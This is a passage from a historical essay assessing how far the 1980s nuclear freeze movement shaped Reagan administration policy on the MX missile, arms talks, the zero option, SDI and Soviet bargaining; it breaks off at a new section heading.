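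McFarlane described the group to Wittner in 1999, and Wittner published the account in Boston Review. McFarlane recalled bringing in the CIA, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department, and telling everyone there to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. Each trip was to include a college, a drive-time radio programme, a civic group and a talk show. The 1982 papers confirm that the group existed and that McFarlane helped to run it, but they give less support to his memory of "a huge effort". Peterson found that the White House sent out confused messages for much of 1982 and failed to carry out Clark's plan before the midterm elections in November.

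The administration also tried to split the coalition. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the Office of Public Liaison, organised a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" that lobbied the state's governor. While Catholic bishops were drafting a letter condemning the arms race, an unsigned December 1982 memo urged the White House to divide them by talking about abortion. Reagan said publicly that foreign agents had helped start the movement, a charge the FBI's findings did not support. In March 1983 he told a convention of evangelicals that he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires".

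This large-scale counter-mobilization by the government itself seems to have changed few minds. Support for a freeze was as high in 1983 as in 1982, and in a poll reported in July 1983, four months after Reagan's speech to the evangelicals, evangelicals favoured a freeze by about three to one. The White House may still have made support less intense or hardened Republican senators' opposition, but asking people whether they liked the idea would not have detected either effect.

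The papers show that officials knew of the campaign and feared it, which is the minimum needed to claim that it influenced them. Peterson thinks the influence ended there. He argues that the White House treated the freeze as a threat to Reagan's re-election and never seriously considered it as a policy. He is probably right about the freeze proposal itself, but the evidence is weaker on whether the campaign affected arms policy in other ways. Most of the memos he cites come from the files of Dole, Gergen and other staff who worked on public relations and outreach. Those files would be full of electoral worries whatever the arms control officials were discussing elsewhere.

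### The MX missiles Congress would not pay for

The administration's clearest material loss was over the MX missile. Wittner reports that it got money for only 50 of the 200 missiles it proposed. The 200 figure is the force planned under President Carter, and by late 1982 Reagan was asking for 100. Depending on which number is the baseline, Congress kept 50 to 150 missiles, carrying 500 to 1,500 warheads, out of the arsenal. On the collective goods criterion, that would be a benefit to the people the campaign spoke for if the campaign caused it.

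When Congress refused in December 1982 to pay for the first five MX missiles, some observers immediately credited the freeze movement. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called the vote the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and said the freeze had stimulated it. But they also wrote that Congress was only withholding the money until the administration could say where it would put the missiles so that they would survive a Soviet first strike. Carter had wanted to keep them moving, and Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had wanted to pack them close together, but neither plan had convinced enough people. Congress might therefore have refused the money even without the freeze movement.

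Later recollections by administration officials are indirect evidence that the campaign had an effect. McFarlane told Wittner that the White House had feared the freeze would weaken support in Congress for new nuclear weapons. George Shultz, who became secretary of state in mid-1982, blamed "the political climate in the United States" in his memoirs for the country's failure to keep up with Soviet missile-building. But both men were guessing at what moved Congress. Testimony or letters from wavering members who voted against the MX because of the freeze would be much better evidence, and Wittner's essay offers none. The vote to fund the missile a week after the House endorsed a freeze also suggests that many members saw the resolution as an easy way to please voters. The campaign probably contributed to the MX cuts, but the difficulty of finding a safe place for the missile may have mattered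 more.

### Reagan's new wording

Reagan had sounded much more warlike in his first year, when he talked publicly in October 1981 about the possibility of a limited nuclear war in Europe. On 17 April 1982 he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them.

The timing suggests that Reagan was responding to the American campaign. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced their freeze resolution in March. On March 16 Reagan told Oklahoma's legislature that a freeze did not go far enough, and on March 31 he told reporters that a nuclear war would have no winners. His radio address came the day after Cavaney's memo and the day before Ground Zero Week, when people in 650 American communities attended talks, films and vigils about nuclear war. Europeans had been protesting in large numbers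 since the previous year, so their marches do not explain why Reagan chose this wording in those weeks.

Documents from the time also show a motive. James Cicconi, an assistant to Reagan's chief of staff, argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". After Reagan's trip to Europe that June, the director of the US Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad, was pleased to report that the president's expressions of sympathy with the peace movement's fears had improved his image. Terry Dolan, a conservative organiser, complained to the White House in July that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". Dolan had a reason to exaggerate, since he wanted Reagan to change course. Even so, these documents and the timing together are close to conclusive evidence that the freeze changed what Reagan said.

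The freeze movement did not consistently soften Reagan's rhetoric. Within a year he was accusing the movement of serving Soviet interests, in the same speech to evangelicals in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Softer rhetoric also did not require a softer policy. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an archival study of the strategic arms talks, argues that after the backlash of the early 1980s the administration kept its competitive aims and changed how it justified them. The administration described new American weapons as making war less likely and Soviet heavy missiles as making it more likely, and played down how well its own new weapons could destroy Soviet missiles in a first strike.

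But the sentence about nuclear war outlasted the campaign. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev put it in their joint statement at Geneva in November 1985.

### An earlier start to strategic arms talks

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which covered long-range missiles and bombers, opened in mid-1982. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, a summary of his earlier research, Jeffrey Knopf (2018) says the administration had wanted to delay new talks until it had finished a huge programme of new weapons. He concludes that pressure from the freeze led it to negotiate with the Soviet Union earlier than it had intended and to hurry to work out its own proposals.

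Two kinds of evidence support this. One is Knopf's statistical work. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he examined American decisions on whether to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War and found that protest against nuclear weapons significantly influenced them. This seems to conflict with Giugni's finding that peace movements had no detectable effect on policy. Both findings can be right, because agreeing to talk is an early and fairly easy step, and researchers generally find that protest has most influence at that stage.

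The other evidence concerns funding for the MX missile. Wittner argues that senators would fund even a smaller number of missiles only if the administration showed that it was serious about disarmament. McFarlane also recalled that to get the money "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". Shultz wrote to Reagan soon after the 1984 election that Congress would not support key weapons without meaningful negotiations. His message dates from the time, but it is quoted in his memoirs, and he chose which documents to quote there.

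The freeze cannot have been the only reason for the talks. Maar dates the administration's announcement of START to autumn 1981, before the campaign had become a national force. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* similarly argues that until the end of 1981 the administration seemed more worried by protest in Europe. The freeze could have turned a vague promise into an actual meeting, but it could not have prompted the promise. No one knows how long Reagan would have waited without the freeze. A delay of six months would have made little difference, but a delay until the new weapons were ready could have lasted for years.

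Knopf found that protesters had little say over the details once negotiations began, and the eventual treaty fits this finding. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that START I, signed in 1991, followed the American idea of stability much more closely than the Soviet one. The treaty cut the heavy Soviet missiles that worried Washington most and placed relatively few limits on the accurate, high-technology weapons in which the United States led. A freeze would have stopped both countries from testing and producing such weapons. However, START I led to deep cuts in existing arsenals, which a freeze would have left in place.

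Knopf took part in the freeze movement as a student and later interned at a group opposing the MX missile, which is a reason to read his conclusions with care. However, he also concluded that the movement had little effect on the terms of the treaties.

### The zero option

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its intermediate-range missiles. This offer, known as the zero option, later became the core of the 1987 treaty that eliminated these missiles on both sides. Writers on the peace movement like to credit this concession to the movement more than any other. They got some support from Richard Burt, a State Department official, who joked to the British campaigner Mary Kaldor on the night of Reagan's announcement that the administration had got the idea from protesters' banners reading "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

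Nearly all of the pressure for the zero option came from Western Europe. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration of Ronald Reagan* describes how the administration fought over the decision. West European leaders wanted talks in 1981 because their voters were restless. Reagan's first national security adviser, Richard Allen, called this "blackmail", while Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, thought the allies needed an answer. In May, after the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt visited, Reagan committed himself to negotiating as well as deploying missiles. He wrote in his memoirs that the zero option came out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". The American freeze campaign had hardly any influence in Washington at that point, so the timing doesn't support the claim that it produced the zero option, despite the title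 of Wittner's article.

The offer may not have been much of a concession at first. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised it, was hostile to most arms control. Haig objected that the Soviet Union would never agree to it and that it would look like a publicity stunt. Thomas Graham, then at the government's arms control agency, remembered it as a way to make sure the talks failed and the missiles were deployed. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said much the same. These are later recollections, but they are more believable because they are embarrassing. The secret directive that set out the policy also gave American negotiators no fallback position, as one would expect if the aim was a Soviet refusal.

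Others in the administration denied this, and Paul Lettow (2006) says in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* that the offer grew out of Reagan's sincere wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. Both accounts could be true, since Perle could have drafted the offer hoping Moscow would reject it and Reagan could have adopted it hoping Moscow would accept. Peterson adds that Reagan preferred "zero" partly because it was easier to explain to the public than a State Department plan that let each side keep up to 100 launchers.

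Allied pressure was also the main influence on the talks over the next two years. In July 1982 Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart on a walk in the woods near Geneva. Peterson reports that Washington studied it for the rest of the summer and then rejected it, even though the huge New York rally had taken place that June. By the end of the year Shultz was warning Reagan that the allies could not withstand the political pressure unless the United States made reasonable proposals, and in March 1983 Reagan offered a limit that would let both sides keep some missiles. The offer did not lead to an agreement, and the first American missiles arrived in Europe late that year despite European efforts to stop them.

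Their protests had still helped to produce an offer that the administration could not easily take back. When Gorbachev moved to accept the elimination of the missiles in 1987, Shultz thought that going back on the offer would be "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher wrote that she had gone along with the original plan in the hope that the Soviet Union would never agree to it. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) describes how Reagan, at the signing, took credit for having invented the zero option six years earlier. Officials were bound by an offer they had made partly to quiet a protest, and campaigners elsewhere could reasonably count that as a success. But that success also depended on a new Soviet leader, whom protesters in 1981 could not have predicted.

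### The speech of January 1984

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory address in which he said that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. He ended with an emotional story about a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally. Papers in the Reagan Library show that he wrote this ending by hand. Jack Matlock, the White House specialist on the Soviet Union who wrote most of the speech, later insisted that he had meant Soviet leaders to take it seriously. Matlock said that when he joined the staff some months earlier, he heard that the president had decided it was time to negotiate.

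Shultz's memoirs connect the speech to protest. He describes an anxious autumn of demonstrations in Europe, during which Reagan told him that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue" he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Reagan was worried about the politics, but he also seems to have wanted abolition for its own sake, since the idea horrified his advisers and is unlikely to have come from a campaign manager.

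The American freeze campaign deserves only modest credit for this speech. By late 1983 the Senate had voted the resolution down, and press coverage was about to drop. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, which Maar thinks reduced support for the campaign. Other pressures were stronger or more recent, including the European marches, the fear of war that had built up on both sides that year, and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that left Reagan "greatly depressed", according to his diary. The film and the freeze were both part of the same rise in public fear, but crediting the campaign with the film would be a stretch.

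The coming election was another reason for Reagan to sound peaceful. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted his re-election plan, recalled that fear of nuclear war remained "a huge vulnerability", and that as late as the summer of 1984 his team thought the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, could still win. The freeze had helped to make nuclear war an election issue, so it may have influenced the speech partly through the election, though no document that historians have cited shows this directly.

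### Rival explanations

Lettow offers the most serious alternative to protest as an explanation for Reagan's arms reduction offers in the 1980s. He describes Reagan as a nuclear abolitionist from 1945, when Warner Brothers stopped him from reading an anti-nuclear poem at a Hollywood rally. As early as 1963, Lettow says, Reagan was arguing that an arms race would strain the Soviet economy until Moscow agreed to deep cuts. On this account, the offers were part of Reagan's own plan, and the protests only coincided with them.

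Reagan's earlier views are strong evidence because they came long before the freeze. They also explain why he proposed to Gorbachev at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 that they abolish all nuclear weapons, though most of his advisers thought abolition unwise. Neither protest nor electoral calculation can explain the proposal, because the freeze campaign was in decline and Reagan had already fought his last election.

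But Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since 1945, so that wish cannot explain why he changed his public language in the spring of 1982, fifteen months into his presidency, or why his government's first offers were ones that many of its own officials expected Moscow to refuse. He had also opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. Knopf suggests that the freeze helped to bring out a hidden anti-nuclear streak in him, and Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* credits abolitionists both in government and at the grass roots. If Reagan's own beliefs and the campaign both mattered in this way, the campaign affected when and how openly he acted on those beliefs, but he would have had the goal without it.

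Another rival is the "peace through strength" account, in which the American build-up forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd". That is wrong about the Reagan White House, whose staff spent a lot of time on the freeze movement. The rest of the account is harder to dismiss, because the Soviet Union rejected the zero option when the United States had no new missiles in Europe to give up, and agreed to it once the United States had them. If the European protesters had kept the missiles out, American negotiators would have had less to trade.

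The history of the MX missile suggests the opposite. Shultz and Frank Carlucci, another senior Reagan official, told a conference in 1993 that the United States' difficulty in deploying the missile pushed it towards arms control. That would make the START talks partly a result of weakness. Wittner argued in History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* that US-Soviet relations remained very poor until early 1985, despite the build-up. A defender of the build-up could answer that economic pressure takes years to work. Settling this requires evidence about what Soviet leaders were thinking.

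Peterson's explanation, electoral tactics, is compatible with the claim that the freeze had influence. If a president softens his language because a campaign has made voters afraid of nuclear war, the campaign has influenced him, whatever he privately thinks of it. Peterson's evidence does rule out that the campaign persuaded the White House. It also raises the possibility that the protests and Reagan's softer language had a common cause in the economy. Unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, Reagan's approval rating fell to 35% soon afterwards, and voters resented rising military budgets while he was cutting social programmes. Cavaney thought the recession would swell any protest that summer. A more popular president might have ignored the same marches, so the freeze probably owed some of its influence to the economy.

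### How much credit the freeze deserves

Wittner makes the largest claims for the movement. He writes that by the early 1990s the freeze campaign, with help from other disarmament groups, "had succeeded in securing its objectives", and that modern arms control resulted primarily from a worldwide citizens' movement. The first claim does not hold up. By then the Cold War was ending for many other reasons, and *Negotiating Primacy* shows that the United States protected some of its most advanced weapons from the treaty that followed. The second claim covers decades and many countries, so the record of one American campaign cannot establish it.

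In *How to Save the World*, David Meyer objects to the kind of evidence Wittner relies on. He argues that politicians prefer to claim the credit, so interviews with them and their memoirs are weak evidence of a movement's influence. He thinks researchers should look instead for policy changes that are hard to explain without the movement. The criticism applies strongly to the Boston Review essay, which relies on Wittner's own interviews. It applies less to remarks that reflect badly on the speakers, such as Graham's account of an offer that was meant to fail. Historians of the freeze can also check recollections, such as McFarlane's, against the White House papers.

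Meyer is more sceptical about evidence than about the freeze. He calls the return of arms control in the early 1980s a response to the movement, and Maar lists him among the writers who think the movement was effective. Maar puts J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson (not the Peterson who studied the White House papers) on the other side. In *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors, 2026), Meyer describes the outcome as "both less and more" than most activists had imagined, and leaves readers to decide whether to call it a victory.

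Knopf's smaller claim, that the campaign brought the talks forward and forced arms control onto the agenda, is his best supported. The timing fits, the White House was visibly worried, and Congress gave officials a practical reason to negotiate. The evidence that the campaign changed Reagan's wording is stronger still. The campaign plausibly contributed to the MX cuts, but nobody has measured how much, and it contributed less to the January 1984 speech. The zero option came from the Europeans and Reagan's own staff.

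Meyer also points out that people stop marching when the government seems to be dealing with the problem, even if it has given them only part of what they wanted. By 1984 Reagan had said that nuclear war must never be fought and had offered the Soviet Union deep arms cuts. Those were gains for the campaign, and they also gave its less committed supporters a reason to stop protesting.

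## Missile defence as a possible backfire of the freeze

Critics of the freeze campaign can argue that it backfired by helping to cause the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Reagan announced what became SDI on television on 23 March 1983. If the campaign helped to cause SDI, it helped to spread into space the arms race it was trying to halt. The argument requires both that without the campaign Reagan would not have made the announcement, or would have made a smaller one, and that SDI left the world further from what the campaigners wanted.

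### What Reagan proposed

Reagan asked American scientists to find "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". He was proposing research, with no particular weapon in mind. The candidates included lasers and interceptors in space, so the press soon called the plan "Star Wars". Reagan wanted to protect the whole population, which is much harder than protecting a few missile silos.

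The plan threatened the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 ground-based interceptors each. The two governments had agreed to this partly because defences encourage the other side to build more missiles. If one country relies on 1,000 warheads to deter an attack and its rival builds a shield that stops half of them, the first country needs 2,000 to do the same damage. Lakoff and York (1989) point out in *A Shield in Space?* that the United States put several warheads on each missile partly in response to Soviet defences in the 1960s. A shield can also make striking first more tempting, because it would only have to stop the missiles the victim had left.

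The treaty allowed research but barred both countries from developing or testing space-based defences. Reagan promised to respect it. Shultz was unsure how far the plan could go without breaking it, and two days after the speech he asked the State Department's legal adviser to find out. SDI also made it harder to agree on cuts in offensive missiles, since neither country would readily give up warheads it might need to get through the other's shield.

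### From the MX missile to the speech

*Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989) reconstructs the months before the speech largely from interviews with the people involved. Baucom was the official historian of the organisation that ran SDI, but he acknowledges where the interviewees' memories conflict.

The story begins in December 1982, when General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, revealed that the heads of the armed services disagreed about the plan to pack MX missiles close together. Support in Congress collapsed. Reagan's administration and the three before it had by then considered more than thirty ways of basing the missile. Even Senator Barry Goldwater, a conservative who said he was not "one of those freeze-the-nuke nuts", thought the country had enough nuclear weapons.

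McFarlane, then the deputy national security adviser, had concluded that autumn that missile defence might be a way out. He told Baucom that the government needed to "outflank the freeze movement". He also wanted something to bargain with in arms talks, and he thought the United States would do better competing on advanced technology than on the number of missiles. During a campaign visit to New York, a discussion with a local official raised the worry that the freeze might undermine Reagan's build-up. McFarlane then told Reagan that he was working on an idea that might get round the movement, and Reagan asked him to report in January.

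Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, reached a similar view by another route. After months of meetings about the MX, he decided that no plan for basing it would work. He was a devout Catholic, and the American bishops were drafting their letter on nuclear weapons. In the late summer of 1982 the Navy's chief of chaplains told him that sailors and officers were leaving because they no longer thought they could serve and live a moral life. Watkins concluded that public support for deterring war by threatening retaliation was declining. On 20 January 1983 he had lunch with Edward Teller, a physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, and Teller assured him that the main technologies for missile defence could be ready within twenty years. Some of the Navy's outside advisers urged caution, but Watkins won over the other Chiefs.

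They put the idea to Reagan on 11 February. Vessey used a line from Watkins's briefing about protecting Americans rather than avenging them, and Reagan told him, "Don't lose those words." Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day records that most of the meeting was about the MX and that "a super idea" came out of it, but does not mention the freeze.

The freeze features more prominently in accounts of what happened next. McFarlane had expected to wait until a commission on the MX reported in April, but in mid-March, according to Baucom, Reagan asked him to hurry. Congress was about to start work on the defence budget, and Reagan wanted to "break something new" in a speech that might reassure the public and stem the freeze. McFarlane suspected that Reagan's political advisers were behind the request. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* similarly reports that McFarlane wanted to go slowly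 while the political advisers wanted a large, fresh idea. The House opened its debate on the freeze resolution on 16 March, and Reagan gave his speech a week later.

Only a few people worked on the announcement. Shultz and Weinberger learned the full plan in mid-March. When Richard Perle heard about it in Europe, he called officials to try to stop it. Reagan did not order a formal study of how missile defence would fit into American strategy until 18 April, when he signed the White House's *Study on Eliminating the Threat Posed by Ballistic Missiles* (1983).

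### Would Reagan have announced it anyway?

The freeze cannot have given Reagan the idea of missile defence, because he had been interested in it for years before senators introduced the freeze resolution in March 1982. In the chapter of his memoirs that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation reproduces, Shultz says that Reagan heard Teller's group describe its research at a California laboratory in 1967. In 1979 Reagan visited the command centre that tracks incoming missiles and was disturbed to learn that it could do nothing to stop them. The 1980 Republican platform promised research on missile defence, and the Nuclear Museum notes that a 1981 presidential directive ordered a "vigorous" research programme. In January 1982 some of Reagan's wealthy friends came to the White House with Teller and urged him to launch a crash programme modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb.

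However, Reagan had been president for 26 months when he made the speech, so his long interest in missile defence does not explain the timing. In 1979 Michael Deaver, one of his campaign advisers, had blocked a proposal to make missile defence a campaign promise because he thought it would make Reagan look too hawkish. In 1983 McFarlane suspected that Deaver was among those pressing for a bold announcement. If McFarlane was right, the most likely reason Deaver changed his mind is that millions of voters now feared nuclear war, and a shield could make Reagan look like a peacemaker.

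Speed also mattered, because a normal review might have stopped the plan. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had recently studied a scheme from High Frontier, a group that several of Reagan's friends supported. High Frontier put the cost at about $24 billion, but DARPA put it at $200 billion to $300 billion. Lakoff and York report that, a year before the speech, DARPA also found no technical grounds for thinking a better defence was possible.

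Frances FitzGerald's *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000) makes the strongest case that SDI was a response to politics at home. Santese's *The SDI* (2023) summarises her view that Reagan's speech announcing it was a rhetorical device to restore his popularity, rescue his weapons programme and win over part of the anti-nuclear movement. FitzGerald adds that many scientists thought a working system impossible. Santese thinks the speech fits the White House's 1982 plan for countering the freeze, which called for showing that Reagan shared the public's fears. In the speech, two weeks after calling the Soviet Union an evil empire, Reagan spoke of ridding the world of nuclear weapons. McFarlane, who wrote the first draft of the missile defence passage, had also helped run the anti-freeze group.

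Lettow disagrees, arguing that SDI came from Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons. He says Reagan kept the State and Defense Departments out because he expected them to obstruct it. Lettow is probably right that Reagan was sincere, since Reagan still refused to trade SDI away in 1986, when the freeze no longer threatened him. Scientists' doubts don't show that he was pretending, because presidents can believe in things that experts think impossible. But Reagan could have believed in missile defence and still chosen to announce it when it would hurt the freeze most.

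The evidence for that choice is decent but thin. It comes mainly from an interview McFarlane gave Baucom several years later, and Time may also have relied on him. McFarlane had some reason to exaggerate his role, and he and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, disagree about who finished drafting the passage. But he had less reason to invent a motive that made a major defence programme look like a manoeuvre against protesters.

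Other pressures pushed Reagan towards the speech. The administration would have needed an answer to the MX problem even without the freeze campaign, because Congress disliked the basing plans on their merits. Watkins's moral worries came from the bishops, who had decided in November 1980 to address nuclear weapons, before the freeze had national influence. Reagan would probably have expanded missile defence research eventually, but the freeze probably led him to announce it sooner and more grandly.

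### What SDI did to the movement

SDI did not stop the House from passing the freeze resolution that May, and polls in 1983 found the freeze as popular as the year before. Shultz claims that many Americans preferred the idea of a shield to a "mere nuclear freeze". The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media goes further and says that SDI dissuaded many people from supporting the movement, but the polls give little sign of this, at least in the first year.

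SDI did make campaigning harder. Santese found that the movement's leaders struggled to organise against a research project, because there were no missiles to point to and no towns chosen to host them. They added SDI to their fact sheets but held no public events specifically about it, and spent the rest of 1983 on the freeze and the American missiles bound for Europe. Scientists and strategists largely took over the argument about SDI.

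Opponents also attacked SDI on different grounds. Many experts said it would not work. Freeze campaigners said it would break the ABM Treaty and start an arms race in space. The British historian and peace campaigner E. P. Thompson called it immoral in a 1985 essay mentioned in The Nation's *March 23, 1983* (2015). Some of these arguments were hard to combine, because a voter who believed the shield would never work had less reason to fear it. An expert could reply that the Soviet Union might build more missiles in case the shield did work, but that argument takes longer to explain than a call to stop building bombs.

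Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984 and afterwards asked about SDI instead. Santese takes this as a sign that Reagan had changed the subject. He probably had, but pollsters also drop questions about campaigns that are fading for other reasons. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a chapter from a history of 1980s activism, says that the movement faltered badly with the arrival of SDI and Reagan's re-election. It also suggests that the movement was easier to co-opt because it had no militant wing. SDI was one of several causes of the decline, along with the shooting down of the Korean airliner and Reagan's own moves towards negotiation.

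### Reykjavik

When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered concessions that made deep cuts in both long-range and intermediate-range missiles look possible. According to Lettow, Reagan then proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev accepted on condition that the United States keep SDI in the laboratory. Reagan refused. Gorbachev said that if he gave way he "would be called a dummy and not a leader" in Moscow, and the meeting ended without a deal.

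The Americans had offered to wait ten years before deploying any defences. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, which Reagan signed that November, he explained that ten years was a compromise between the Soviet Union's wish for as long a delay as possible and his own refusal to let a move to defence be delayed beyond 1996. Three months later, in a *Diary Entry* (1987), he proposed giving an international force control of a finished shield, as he was still looking for a way to keep talking without conceding on SDI.

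The abolition of nuclear weapons was unlikely even if Reagan had given way on SDI. Most of his advisers opposed it, and Britain, France and China had not agreed to give up their weapons. The missile cuts also discussed at Reykjavik were a more realistic loss. The two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles 14 months later, once Gorbachev had stopped tying it to SDI. According to an account of the State Department's records in War on the Rocks, the basic formula for the strategic treaty dates from the same month, but the two governments did not sign that treaty until 1991. SDI probably delayed both agreements, though other disputes also held up the second.

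Defenders of SDI reply that without it the Soviet Union might never have offered the concessions that were lost at Reykjavik. Lettow argues that the Soviet Union negotiated seriously because it feared the cost and technology of a race in defences. Shultz called SDI "the ultimate bargaining chip", although Reagan refused to trade it. It could still have worked as a threat, since Gorbachev was plainly eager to stop it. But Lettow and Shultz infer Soviet motives mostly from Soviet complaints, and Gorbachev's wish to block SDI does not show that he would have refused to cut missiles if SDI had not existed. He also had economic reasons to want an end to the arms race.

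### How strong the charge is

SDI was clearly a setback for the freeze's own programme. It gave the Soviet Union a reason to build more missiles, and the American government had spent more than $60 billion on it by the end of the century without producing a working system. Whether SDI made people safer is less clear. It did harm if it mainly delayed arms cuts, but it may have done some good if it mainly frightened Moscow into negotiating.

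The freeze campaign is also responsible only for the difference it made. If Reagan would have launched a quieter programme a year or two later without the freeze, the campaign is not to blame for all the money spent on SDI or for the whole dispute at Reykjavik. He had wanted both a missile shield and a world without nuclear weapons before the freeze began, and those goals would have made him reluctant to bargain SDI away anyway.

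SDI is still a plausible example of partial backfire. An official who worked on the speech said the president hoped it would stem the movement, the timing fits, and the announcement made campaigning harder. That is enough to count SDI against the freeze, but not to show that the campaign did more harm than good. The same public pressure also helped bring forward the strategic arms talks, and the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that SDI would not have happened without the freeze.

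## The peace movements and the Soviet leadership

Western peace campaigners could threaten their own governments with electoral defeat, but they had no such power over Soviet leaders. Critics can therefore argue that the campaigners helped Moscow and got nothing back. If Soviet leaders expected demonstrators to keep the new American missiles out of Europe, they had no reason to give up their own in exchange, and the protests may have delayed the disarmament the marchers wanted. Admirers can reply that the Soviet Union did give up its missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), and that the movements helped Mikhail Gorbachev decide to do so.

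The two claims concern different periods, 1981–83 and 1985–87, so both could be right. Nearly all the Soviet evidence on either claim is about the West European movements against the cruise and Pershing II missiles, and it hardly mentions the American freeze movement. Historians still cannot access the Soviet General Staff's archives, so they rely on memoirs, interviews and notes of leaders' meetings.

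### Did Moscow hold out for the protesters?

In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, who had become Soviet leader a month earlier, offered to limit the Soviet missile launchers facing NATO to 162, the number of British and French missiles. *Soviet Strategy To Derail US INF Deployment*, a secret CIA study from February 1983, explains that the Soviet Union would retire 250 old missiles and either scrap or move east 81 of its 243 modern SS-20s. The cut was large, but the Soviet Union would keep 486 warheads opposite NATO, three on each remaining SS-20, while the United States would still have to cancel all 572 missiles it planned to send.

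Other Soviet moves also look like attempts to gain time. In November 1982 Andropov's predecessor, Leonid Brezhnev, asked the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, not to let the deployment go ahead automatically. Moscow also rejected the compromise that the two chief negotiators had worked out on their "walk in the woods" that summer, though Washington rejected it too.

An undated White House staff paper from about March 1983, in the Reagan Library's *Propaganda, Communication, Media, etc* folder on the Soviet Union, forecast that Soviet pressure would continue in three phases. Until early summer, Moscow would press for a new American proposal. It would then make more realistic offers, all requiring NATO to postpone the missiles, and from October it would openly threaten West Germany. The staff believed that NATO could never reverse a postponement. Their only mention of the American freeze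 campaign was a guess that some Soviet threats might be meant for its supporters.

The White House paper said Moscow wanted to stop the deployment altogether, but the CIA's analysts thought Soviet leaders must have considered a deal that banned the Pershing II and allowed some cruise missiles. The analysts also reported that Soviet officials had privately said they expected NATO to go ahead.

The best evidence on that point is a rough draft of the minutes from 31 May 1983, when the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed how to respond to the missiles (Politburo of the CC CPSU, 1983). Nobody predicted that demonstrators would stop the deployment. Andropov saw signs that NATO would carry out its plan in full. Nikolai Tikhonov, the prime minister, said that NATO would "of course" place the missiles in Western Europe, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said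 that many Western countries were ready for them.

The Politburo still wanted the protesters' help. Andropov called for a wider effort to "mobilize public opinion" in Western Europe and America. He also liked a suggestion by Willy Brandt, a former West German chancellor, to merge the INF talks with the talks on long-range weapons. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wanted to offer a 50% cut that included British and French weapons. When Tikhonov objected that Britain and France would never agree, Ustinov answered that the proposal would then "sound all over the world". He also said the Soviet Union should install every missile it had planned.

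So by May 1983 Soviet leaders were designing offers for a Western audience even though they expected to lose the fight over the missiles. The American freeze campaign did not come up by name, although the House of Representatives had passed a freeze resolution earlier that month.

We can't tell from one meeting what the same men had hoped for in 1981 or 1982. Gromyko seems to have been more optimistic only weeks before. In an internal statement in April, he said he thought pressure from the West German peace movement would prevent the deployment. Ustinov had doubted this in June 1982, as had Andropov in January 1983.

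Even leaders who doubted that the protests would work might have held out because of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet leaders valued a Europe without new American missiles at 10 and an immediate compromise at 4. If they waited and the missiles came, they could still get a slightly worse compromise, worth 3. Let p be the chance that the protesters succeed. Waiting is the better choice if

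10p + 3(1 − p) > 4,

which holds for any p above 1/7, or about 14%. If waiting meant losing all chance of a deal, p would have to exceed 40%. Soviet negotiators had hinted that they would walk out if the missiles came, but according to the CIA they had also indicated that they would go on negotiating. The second message suggests that they thought waiting would cost them little.

The protests therefore probably made Moscow slower to bargain, but nobody can say by how much. Soviet leaders might have refused to trade away the SS-20s in any case. The early talks might also not have happened without the protests, because West European leaders had pressed Washington to negotiate partly to calm their own voters.

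### Soviet money and Reagan's charge

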